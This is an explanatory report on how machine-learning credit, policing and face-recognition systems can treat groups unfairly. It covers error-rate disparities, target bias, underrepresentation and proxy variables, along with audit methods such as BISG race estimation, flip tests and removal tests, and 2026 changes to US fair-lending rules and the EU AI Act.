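# Sources of unfair outcomes in machine-learning systems and how detectable each is

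## Four ways a prediction system can treat people unfairly

Lenders, police forces and courts use software that predicts something about a person from records about other people. A bank estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, a police force ranks people or places for attention, and a face-recognition system estimates whether two photographs show the same person. To build such a system, developers give a learning algorithm a large set of past cases. The algorithm produces a *model*, a formula that links the facts of a case to its outcome. The developers then apply the model to people whose outcomes they don't know.

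A prediction system's results often differ between groups. COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants, as Suresh and Guttag (2021) recount in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. Such a difference can have several causes, which require different tests and remedies.

### How a model learns from past cases

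A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications in a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. The groups differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on the basis of which the law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. A person's *group membership* is their value for that attribute.

The lender wants to know who will default, so default is the *target* that the model predicts (much of the literature calls it the "label"). The model's *inputs*, or "features", are the information it uses about each applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments. The *training data* are the lender's files on earlier borrowers. Each file pairs a borrower's inputs with the outcome the lender recorded for the loan.

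The simplest model is a lookup table. Suppose 300 earlier borrowers had a low income and two missed payments, and 90 of them defaulted. A new applicant with the same inputs gets a *score* of 0.30. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the ideal score as the frequency of the outcome among people who share the same inputs. No lender has enough files to fill such a table. Twenty inputs with five possible values each make about 95 trillion combinations, so nearly every cell would be empty. The learning algorithm instead fits a formula to the cases on file and uses it to estimate scores for the other combinations. When a combination is rare in the training data, its score depends mostly on people with other combinations, which causes much of the trouble with scoring small groups.

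The lender turns scores into decisions by refusing applicants whose score lies above a *threshold*. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $3,000, a loan to someone with probability *p* of default brings in 1,000(1 − *p*) − 3,000*p* dollars on average. This is negative when *p* exceeds 0.25, so the lender refuses applicants above 0.25. If both mistakes cost the lender the same, it would refuse applicants above 0.5. The calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant unless someone adds it.

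Before using the model, the lender tests it on files held back from training. Suresh and Guttag describe a possible split of 1,000 files for a loan model: 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. If a fifth of those files came from group B and a fifth of group B defaulted, the final test would contain about 12 defaulters from group B, too few to tell us much about how the model treats them.

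### Counting the errors

A lender normally cannot count its model's mistakes, because it does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that for one year it scored all 10,000 applicants, granted every loan regardless of score, and later compared the scores with who repaid. In the table, "flagged" means the applicant's score was above the threshold, so the lender would otherwise have refused the loan.

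| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Defaulted, flagged | 480 | 320 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Repaid, flagged | 720 | 480 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 6,480 | 1,120 |
| Share flagged | 15% | 40% |
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 20% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. It is 10 per cent in group A, where 800 of 8,000 people defaulted, and 20 per cent in group B, where 400 of 2,000 did. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags as having it. In group B, the model flagged 480 of the 1,600 people who repaid, or 30 per cent. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. In group B, the model missed 80 of the 400 defaulters, or 20 per cent.

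The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the model flagged. It is easily confused with the share of flagged people who would have repaid, which is 60 per cent in both groups (720 of 1,200 and 480 of 800). The groups are equal on that second measure, but the false positive rate is three times higher for group B. When base rates differ, no realistic model can equalise all such measures at once.

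The names "false positive" and "false negative" also depend on which outcome counts as positive. This lender counts default as positive, so a false positive is a creditworthy person who is denied a loan. Suresh and Guttag count repayment as positive in their loan example, which makes the same mistake a false negative. Anyone comparing two audits should first check which outcome each one counts as positive.

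A false positive harms the applicant, who is refused a loan, while a false negative harms the lender, who loses money. Suresh and Guttag note a similar split in policing, where a force may care most about missing few high-risk people and residents may care most about not being wrongly labelled high-risk. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a model makes or how accuracy differs between groups. The lender's model correctly classifies 84 per cent of applicants overall, but 87 per cent of group A and 72 per cent of group B.

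### Disparity and unfairness

The model flags 40 per cent of group B and 15 per cent of group A. That gap is a *disparity*, a measured difference between groups. A disparity alone does not prove *unfairness*, which is a difference that is wrong. Group B defaulted twice as often as group A in the invented year, so even a model that flagged exactly the 1,200 defaulters would have flagged 20 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A.

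Whether that remaining gap is acceptable is a moral question, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about it. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. One account objects to decisions based on irrelevant characteristics. Under this account, group B has no complaint about a model that relies on missed payments, provided that missed payments predict default. A second objects to needlessly coarse generalisations, and would apply if the lender could have asked for rent records but did not. A third objects to compounding an earlier injustice. If people in group B miss payments because employers shut them out of steady work, refusing them loans adds to the harm even when the prediction is correct. The lender may then have a duty to give missed payments less weight, even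 if that makes its predictions less accurate. The other three accounts object to the decision maker's prejudice, to the demeaning message that a decision sends, and to penalising people for things they cannot control. The chapter treats none of the six as complete.

Equal refusal rates can hide unfair treatment too. If the lender picked 300 people from group B at random and refused them, its refusal rate would be 15 per cent in both groups. About 240 of those 300 would have repaid, and they would have good reason to complain.

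US law makes a related distinction between *disparate treatment*, in which a decision maker directly takes a protected attribute into account, and *disparate impact*, in which a rule that is neutral on its face has a discriminatory effect and no legitimate business justification. The law article *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) found that borrowers could bring disparate-impact claims under both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A rule from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2026) has since removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. In October, two organisations sued to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. The rule does not amend the Fair Housing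 Act or state and local laws, so lenders still have legal as well as moral reasons to measure their disparities.

### The four sources

Current lists of what can go wrong owe much to two works. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) asked how US employment discrimination law would handle a model that discriminates without anyone intending it. They went through the steps of building a model, covering the choice of target, the examples, the inputs, and the problem of inputs that correlate with group membership. Suresh and Guttag later distinguished seven sources of harm, arising at stages from data collection to everyday use. Several of the seven call for similar checks, so someone testing a finished system can use four categories that cover most of the problems.

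*Discriminatory inputs* are data that reflect earlier unequal treatment, either in the facts about each person or in the target. The facts are affected when the invented lender counts years as a customer in an applicant's favour, because for decades it opened no branches where group B lives. The target is affected because the lender's staff telephone late payers in group A before marking a loan as defaulted, but mark loans in group B at once. The *recorded outcome* (a loan marked as defaulted) then differs from the *true outcome* (a borrower who failed to repay) in a way that disadvantages one group. This is *target bias*, and it distorts the test as well as the model. Suppose 100 of group B's 400 recorded defaulters had in fact paid in full a month late, and the model flagged 80 of them. The lender's table counts those 80 as correct predictions, but they are false positives, so group B's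 real false positive rate is 560 out of 1,700, or about 33 per cent.

A system has *unequal error rates* when it makes a given kind of mistake more often for one group than for another. The lender's model flags 480 people in group B who repay, but would have flagged 160 at group A's rate.

*Underrepresentation* means that the training data contain too few examples of a group, or too little information about each member, for the model to learn the group well. Most of the lender's past borrowers were salaried people in group A, among whom a swing in monthly income often came before a default. Many applicants in group B run seasonal businesses, where income swings every year without signalling a default, but the files contain too few of them for the algorithm to learn this. Sampling in proportion to the population does not fix this, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population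 still supplies only 5 per cent of the examples. As an example of too little information about each person, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) describes employers who judge applicants by the reputation of their college. These employers overlook able people from groups that attend well-regarded colleges less often, and finding out more about each applicant costs money.

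*Inference of sensitive attributes* occurs when a model works out group membership from other data. The lender deletes the column that contains it, but keeps postcode, shopping history and type of phone, and the model treats applicants much as it would have done with the column in place. An input, or a combination of inputs, that reveals group membership is a *proxy*. No single input has to reveal much. *Classification* mentions visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history full of them can support a fairly accurate guess. (Suresh and Guttag use "proxy" more broadly, for any measurable stand-in for an idea, such as a credit score for creditworthiness.)

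Unlike the other three sources, unequal error rates are both a harm and a symptom. The 320 extra people in group B whom the model wrongly flags lose a loan whatever the reason. But each of the other sources can produce unequal error rates, and so can a difference in base rates alone, so the size of the gap does not reveal the cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical models that both perform worse for women. One misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and improves when a researcher adds more records of women who had heart attacks. The other predicts which job applicants are suitable, based on human ratings of earlier candidates. Adding more women to its training data does not help, because the ratings themselves are skewed. Likewise, a lender cannot fix target bias by buying more data.

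Some harm falls outside all four. A loan officer may follow a high score for applicants in group B and overrule it for applicants in group A. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of harm deployment bias, and you can't find it by examining the model alone.

### What a test needs

Tests for these sources use data on group membership, data on true outcomes, and access to the system, though few tests need all three in full.

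Nobody can separate the two columns of the table without knowing which group each person belongs to. Many lenders do not have this information, so an auditor has to work with *estimated group membership*, a guess based on details such as surname and address.

True outcomes are hard to obtain because the lender sees repayment only from the people it approves, a problem called *selective outcomes*. If the lender had acted on its scores, it would have lent to 6,800 people in group A and 1,200 in group B, and seen 320 and 80 of them default, respectively. It would not have learned that 720 of the people it rejected in group A and 480 in group B would have repaid, so it could not have calculated either group's false positive rate. If there is also target bias, the auditor needs evidence about repayment that does not come from the lender's own labels for its loans.

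People checking a system have different levels of access to it. An outsider may see only the decisions. A regulator or hired auditor may also get the scores and inputs, or permission to submit altered applications and see how the score changes, and occasionally the training data. The program code matters less than people tend to expect, because an auditor can learn most of what is relevant from the data that went into the model and its responses to chosen cases.

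Each test requires different data. An auditor can compare refusal rates using only decisions and group membership, but comparing error rates also requires true outcomes. Checking whether the inputs reveal group membership requires the inputs and group membership, but not outcomes. Finding out who is missing from the training data requires access to those data or a reliable description of them, which the company that built the model usually holds.

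## The data and access that a check requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to record and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A bank may therefore know the race of its mortgage applicants but not of its credit card applicants. The ban helps keep race out of credit decisions, but it also leaves the bank without recorded data on race to check its card decisions for disparities.

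### Asking, linking and estimating

Asking people is the most direct method, though their answers still need interpretation. Applicants for a US mortgage can list up to five racial and ethnic categories. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), an analysis for the news organisation The Markup, counted each applicant under the first category listed, so mixed-race applicants did not appear as a group. Other people don't answer at all. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that US health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it. If the people a lender treats worst are also the most likely to leave the question blank, comparing only those who answered will understate the gap.

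An auditor can also link the lender's files to another record that lists group membership, such as North Carolina's voter register, which includes names and self-reported race. Linking misses anyone absent from the second record, and it puts a sensitive attribute next to a loan file. A trusted third party can reduce this privacy risk by doing the matching itself and giving the lender only group totals. Auditors can't link loan files to recent US census returns, because the Census Bureau publishes counts by surname and area rather than records of named people, but they can use those counts to estimate group membership.

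### How a surname and an address become a probability

The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, used it in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties of that size. Much of the literature calls the result "proxy race". Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

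P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

where *r* is a group, *s* a surname and *g* an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum runs over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B. The applicant's district holds 0.02 per cent of everyone in group A and 0.005 per cent of everyone in group B. Multiplying the surname share by the district share gives 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001 for group A and 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025 for group B. Group A's share of the total is 0.0001 ÷ 0.000125, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group A is 80 per cent.

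An auditor can easily use the wrong geographic figure. Suppose group A has 10 million members nationwide and group B has 50 million. The district then contains 2,000 people from A and 2,500 from B, so A makes up 44 per cent of it. Multiplying the surname figure by the district's make-up would give 44 per cent instead of 80. This leaves out the fact that the surname is five times as common in group A, which supplies half of its bearers despite being one-fifth the size of group B.

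BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group, but they often are related because relatives with the same surname live near each other. BIFSG, a version that adds first names, relies on the same kind of assumption. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) explains that marriage causes another error, because when a woman takes her husband's surname, it is a clue to his race rather than hers. The resulting bias in a group's average is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much less likely BISG is to place these women in their own group, and how much their outcomes differ from those of other women in it. If the three were 10 per cent, 50 percentage points and 8 percentage points, the bias would be 0.4 percentage points.

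The auditor then has to use the probabilities to assign people to groups. The auditor can place each person in the most likely group, which counts the applicant above wholly as a member of A, or divide each person between groups, which counts the applicant as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B. The two methods can produce different gaps between groups from the same files. If the auditor sets a minimum probability for placing someone in a group, the result can also depend heavily on that minimum.

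### How misplaced people change the measured gap

Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of applicants from group A and 50 per cent from group B, a gap of 20 points. Of the applicants an auditor places in A, 5 per cent actually belong to B, and of those placed in B, 25 per cent actually belong to A. If the misplaced applicants are approved at the same rates as their true groups, the approval rate is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 50 = 69 per cent among those placed in A and 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 55 per cent among those placed in B, so the measured gap is 14 points. Under this assumption, the measured gap always equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two misplaced shares, here 20 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.25).

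But misplaced people are often not typical of their group. BISG uses addresses, so it tends to put members of A who live among members of B into group B, and these people may also share their neighbours' financial circumstances. Suppose the lender approved only 45 of the 100 misplaced members of A, and 35 of the 50 misplaced members of B, who live in richer districts. The true approval rates are still 70 and 50 per cent, and the auditor misplaces as many people as before, but the measured gap is now larger than the true one.

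| | Misplaced people typical of their true group | Misplaced people resemble their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, placed in A | 69% | 72.5% |
| Approval rate, placed in B | 55% | 46.25% |
| Measured gap | 14 points | 26 points |
| True gap | 20 points | 20 points |

Xin and colleagues observed both effects in data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose race they knew from the voter register. They estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and ZIP code, and placed each voter in the most likely group. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age group and sex in that ZIP code. All the premiums were for a hypothetical driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

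The estimates matched self-reported race for 81 per cent of voters overall, but for 91 per cent of white voters and only 65 per cent of Black voters. The method classified nearly a third of Black voters as white. An auditor who looked only at the overall accuracy would miss the difference between groups.

Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters' by self-reported race and $3.42 more by estimated race, an overstatement of 29 per cent. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their true group, which reduced the gap between the estimated groups to $1.71. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was slightly too small, at $3.32 instead of $3.55. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the overstatement for Black voters, whose gap was $1.74 by self-reported race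 and $2.27 by estimated race.

The gap grew because both the errors and the premiums varied with geography. For every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had beyond its expected share, the method's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. The study's design probably makes this effect larger, since its premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. Neighbourhood matters less to a lender that looks at each applicant's own debts, so an auditor of loans cannot correct a measured gap simply by reducing it by 29 per cent.

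Other studies disagree about whether using estimated race usually makes gaps look larger or smaller. Xin and colleagues cite two analyses of mortgage data, by Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018), in which estimated race exaggerated the gap. Greenwald and colleagues (2024), who used photographs as their benchmark for race, found that estimated race understated the gap in loan approvals. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) concludes that BISG generally makes gaps look too small and proposes a correction called BIRDiE.

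Their correction uses differences between surnames within an area. Suppose a lender approves 68 per cent of applicants with one surname, 90 per cent of whom belong to group A, and 52 per cent of applicants with another surname, 10 per cent of whom belong to A. The rest belong to group B. If surname is related to approval only through group, the approval rates must be 70 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. BIRDiE applies this idea across many surnames and areas. Its central assumption is that people of the same race, area and other recorded characteristics have the same chance of approval whatever their surname. That would be false if loan officers reacted to the surname itself.

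### A range of possible gaps

Kallus and colleagues proved that, without such an assumption, an auditor who has only estimates of group membership can generally establish only a range of possible gaps. For example, suppose two neighbourhoods send a lender 100 applications each. In the first, 80 applicants belong to group A and 20 to group B, and the lender approves 70 of the 100. In the second, 20 belong to group A and 80 to group B, and the lender approves 50. The auditor knows these totals but not which group each applicant belongs to.

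The totals fit two extreme cases and everything between them. In one, the lender refused all 20 members of B in the first neighbourhood and approved all 20 members of A in the second. It therefore approved 90 of A's 100 applicants and 30 of B's, a gap of 60 points in A's favour. In the other, it approved all 20 members of B in the first neighbourhood and refused all 20 members of A in the second. That makes 50 approvals for A and 70 for B, a gap of 20 points in B's favour.

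Better evidence of group membership would narrow this range, but more applications of the same kind would not. If the neighbourhoods were split 98 to 2 instead of 80 to 20, for example, the gap would have to lie between 16 and 24 points.

Weighting applicants by their probabilities of belonging to each group, as auditors often do with BISG, gives a single figure of 12 points for the original example. That figure is correct if approval within each neighbourhood is unrelated to group. But that assumption rules out the possibility that the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently.

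Kallus and colleagues tested their method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race, so they could check the results. They hid the race of 14,903 applicants and estimated it from county, income or both. All the ranges contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were wide and all included zero. The public files contain no surnames, so the researchers could not test BISG, which would probably have given narrower ranges than county alone. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well and the ranges were narrow. A range that lies wholly above zero is strong evidence of a gap, because it does not depend on how the errors in estimating race are distributed. When the range includes zero, an auditor who reports a single figure should state the assumption behind it.

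### What public records can show

The Markup's mortgage analysis used HMDA data, which include applicants' race, so it did not need to estimate race. The 2019 data cover more than 17 million applications to over 5,500 institutions. Martinez narrowed them to about 2.4 million applications for ordinary home-purchase loans without government insurance that ended in a loan or a refusal. The analysis then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of refusal while holding the others fixed. Its 17 variables included race, income, loan amount, property value, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the share of the property's value that the applicant borrowed.

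The odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for similar white applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants. Ratios of odds overstate ratios of probability when refusals are common. If a lender refuses 10 per cent of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high mean that it refuses about 17 per cent of similar Black applicants, rather than 18.

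Lenders objected that the analysis omitted credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association, in *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, added that regulators do not accept refusal gaps in HMDA data alone as a test of fair lending. The objection has force. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 650, and among applicants with equal incomes and debts, 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another fall below that line. A regression without credit scores would show one group facing twice the refusals, although the lender applied the same rule to everyone. (Whether the scores themselves carry the effects of past discrimination is another matter.)

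The Markup could not settle the dispute, because lenders report credit scores to the government but the CFPB withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. The bureau found that Black applicants had a median score of 694 in 2019, nearly 60 points lower than white applicants. It also found that people of colour were refused more often when it held scores constant. Credit scores therefore probably explain part of The Markup's gap but not all of it, and outsiders cannot tell how much from the public data. The lender Fairway replied that its own analysis had found no statistically significant disparities, but outsiders could not check that claim either.

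Public records also contain much less data on a single lender than on the whole country. The Markup tested the 72 lenders with at least 5,000 applications in its data and found statistically significant results for only 26. The records do not show whether loans were repaid, so an auditor cannot compare error rates using them alone.

### Putting questions to the system

An auditor who can submit applications to a lender's model can test it more directly. For example, the auditor could take 500 real applications, change only the postcode in each, and record how many decisions change. If refusals rose from 15 to 22 per cent, the new postcodes must have caused the increase, because nothing else differed. The auditor doesn't need to know the applicants' race or have their repayment records.

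The result shows only the effect of the change the auditor made. It does not show how many real applicants live in the affected postcodes, or what would happen if income and job history changed along with the address. Some altered applications describe people who are very unlikely to exist, so the model's response to them may not matter in practice. Outsiders also face a practical problem when they test a lender, because an invented applicant has no credit file to retrieve.

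Comparing two real people gives much weaker evidence. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Sex discrimination could explain the gap, but so could differences in their credit scores or in the number of cards or loans in their own names. One pair of decisions is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

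### What full files add

The complaint led New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to examine the records of Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), its staff reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants and ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

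The files also showed why spouses who shared their finances had received different offers. These spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. The bank could name the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained to the Department.

This evidence is stronger than The Markup's in one respect, because the Department could take credit histories into account, but it is harder for anyone else to check. The Department did not publish regression coefficients, margins of error or a full list of the variables it held constant, and it did not explain how it determined applicants' sex, which lenders may not ask about. The finding also covers only whether men and women with equal credit histories were treated equally. The Department noted that credit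 histories reflect past discrimination, so equal treatment can still pass on an earlier disadvantage.

### Why software can be easier to examine than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, even though their decisions can be hard to explain. The Apple Card affair, for example, began with anger at an algorithm that no customer service agent could explain. A loan officer may give a false reason for a refusal or sincerely not know the real one, and cannot be made to decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. An auditor can run this test on a model thousands of times.

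The same argument applies to how developers build the model. Their choices of target, inputs and training data leave records, and an auditor can change one choice, retrain the model and compare the results. The invented lender from earlier refuses 40 per cent of group B and 15 per cent of group A, a gap of 25 points. If removing years as a customer from the inputs cut the gap to 19 points, and the model still predicted default almost as well, the lender would have trouble defending that input as a business necessity. Kleinberg and colleagues propose dividing a disparity this way between the choice of target, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. The remainder reflects differences that existed between the groups before anyone built the model.

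These checks depend on conditions that few outsiders can secure. The lender must keep the training data, the list of inputs it considered and the version of the model that made each decision. Someone must have the legal power to inspect these records, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues tie their argument to regulation. The auditor also needs reliable data on group membership and outcomes, because a retrained model would reproduce any target bias. Finally, the decision must come from the software. In US mortgage lending, staff can override the automated recommendation, and the public HMDA data omit that recommendation, so an outsider cannot tell whether the program or a person refused a given application.

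### Who must test, and who may

US law allows lenders to measure disparities, but many have no general duty to do so. Regulation B lets a creditor ask about race and sex to test its own compliance. The Dodd-Frank Act also requires lenders to collect such data on small-business owners, under a rule that the CFPB revised effective June 30, 2026 (Congress.wiki, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Some regulators do their own testing, such as New York's Department of Financial Services, which regularly examines all state-chartered banks. Colorado's draft testing framework for insurers would let them estimate race.

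The consequences of finding a disparity have changed, however, since the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Section 1002.6(a) had referred to it as an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The new rule was published on April 22 and took effect in July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that in it the bureau took the position for the first time that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The bureau adopted the rule after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

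A gap in refusal rates without a business justification could once support a claim under Regulation B by itself. Under the new rule, the claimant has to show disparate treatment, for instance that a lender deliberately chose a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race. Refusal rates rarely reveal a lender's purpose. Records of how the lender chose its inputs are more likely to reveal it, so access to full files is more important under the new rule.

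The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October in federal court in Massachusetts, Rouzer reported. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counted this as the second suit against the rule, and the litigation was still open at that point. The rule changed the regulation but not the Act's text, so a court could still interpret the Act differently.

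The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still allows disparate-impact claims, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Many state laws do too, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advised creditors not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).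 Mortgage lenders therefore face stronger legal pressure to measure disparities than credit card issuers, for whom the pressure depends more on the states where they lend.

The European Union has taken a different approach, which combines a duty to look for bias with permission to use sensitive data for the purpose. Article 10 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and several used in policing and biometric identification. Article 10(5) lets providers process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. (Sex and age are not special categories, so providers do not need this exception to use them.)

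To use this permission, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It must restrict and document access, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring. In its original proposal for the package, the European Commission also sought to extend the permission to providers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk list.

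## Testing the inputs for protected attributes and traces of past discrimination

A model's inputs can disadvantage a group in three ways. First, the model may use the protected attribute openly, for example to charge women more for the same loan. Second, an input may record earlier unequal treatment. A count of arrests depends on where officers patrolled as well as on what people did, and a past refusal of credit depends on another lender's judgement. Third, an input may be less accurate for one group. Suppose the invented lender calculates annual income by multiplying the latest month's earnings by twelve. This is about right for a salaried worker in group A. But a tour guide in group B who earns $60,000 a year, including $9,000 in August and $1,000 in February, has a recorded income of $108,000 if she applies just after August and $12,000 if she applies just after February.

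### Listing the inputs

An auditor starts by listing everything that can affect the decision, including any rules that reject applicants before the model scores them and any adjustments staff make afterwards. For each input, the auditor notes who collected it, whether somebody else's decision shaped it, and whether the lender collects it the same way for everyone. Part of the invented lender's list might look like this.

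| Input | Source | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as a customer | The lender's accounts | For decades it had no branches where group B lives | Remove it and retrain |
| Earlier refusals of credit | The lender's files | Loan officers may have been prejudiced | Remove it and retrain |
| Income | Latest month times twelve | Wrong for seasonal workers | Compare with tax returns |
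| Missed payments | Credit bureau | Some creditors report late payments sooner than others | Compare with bank statements |

To check an input's accuracy, the auditor needs a better measurement of it for a sample of people. For income, the auditor could ask 200 applicants from each group for their tax returns. If the lender's figure came within 10 per cent of the income on the tax return for 184 people in group A but only 110 in group B, the input would be far less accurate for group B. Asking applicants for twelve months of earnings would fix the problem, whereas deleting income would probably make the model worse for everybody.

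### The flip test

To find out whether a model uses the protected attribute itself, an auditor changes only that attribute in an application and checks whether the decision changes. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, write the model as *y* = *G*(*x*ₚ, *x*₋ₚ), where *x*ₚ is the attribute and *x*₋ₚ is all the other inputs. If *x*′ₚ is a different value of the attribute, then *G*(*x*ₚ, *x*₋ₚ) − *G*(*x*′ₚ, *x*₋ₚ) is the attribute's effect on that one decision. This assumes that the same inputs always give the same output. If the output varies at random, the auditor has to run each version several times.

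Suppose the lender's model does use group membership, and an auditor runs 1,000 applications through it twice, once labelled A and once labelled B. The decision is the same both times for 965 applications, while 31 are approved only as A and 4 only as B. Being labelled B therefore lowers the approval rate by a net 2.7 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, uses only the 35 decisions that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 4 would occur about once in 290,000 tries. The auditor should report both counts as well as the net figure, because a split of 20 to 20 would leave no net gap even though the label had changed the decision for 40 applicants.

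If the lender deletes the group column, the flip test has nothing to change, so it will show no effect however large the gap in refusals. The test also holds fixed every input that differs between groups for historical reasons. Suppose each year as a customer lowers an applicant's score by 0.01, and applicants who score above 0.25 are refused. A woman in group B who has been a customer for two years scores 0.28, and relabelling her as a member of group A doesn't change that. But if she had grown up in group A, near a branch, she might have been a customer for eight years, scored 0.22 and got the loan. To test for this, the auditor has to change the years along with the label, which means assuming how many years she would have had, and nobody can check that assumption for an individual.

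Flip tests have the same limitation when applied to real underwriting software. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that race-blind government underwriting systems are less likely to approve minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage. A flip test on those systems would show no change in their decisions. That would be good evidence that they don't use race directly, but it wouldn't show whether the credit scores carry the effects of earlier discrimination.

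### The removal test

An auditor can study a suspect input by removing it, retraining the model on the same past cases, and comparing the refusal gap and accuracy before and after. The table shows the results for the invented lender, using data from the year it granted every loan and so learned who repaid. The threshold stays at 0.25. Profit is $1,000 for each repaid loan minus $3,000 for each default, counting only people the model would have approved.

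| Model | Refused, group A | Refused, group B | Gap | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 15% | 40% | 25 points | 84.0% | $6.40 million |
| Without years as a customer | 16% | 35% | 19 points | 83.7% | $6.32 million |
| Without missed payments | 16% | 34% | 18 points | 79.8% | $5.52 million |

Removing years as a customer from the inputs narrows the gap by 6 points and costs the lender about 1 per cent of its profit. The model then refuses fewer creditworthy people in group B (395, down from 480) but more in group A (810, up from 720).

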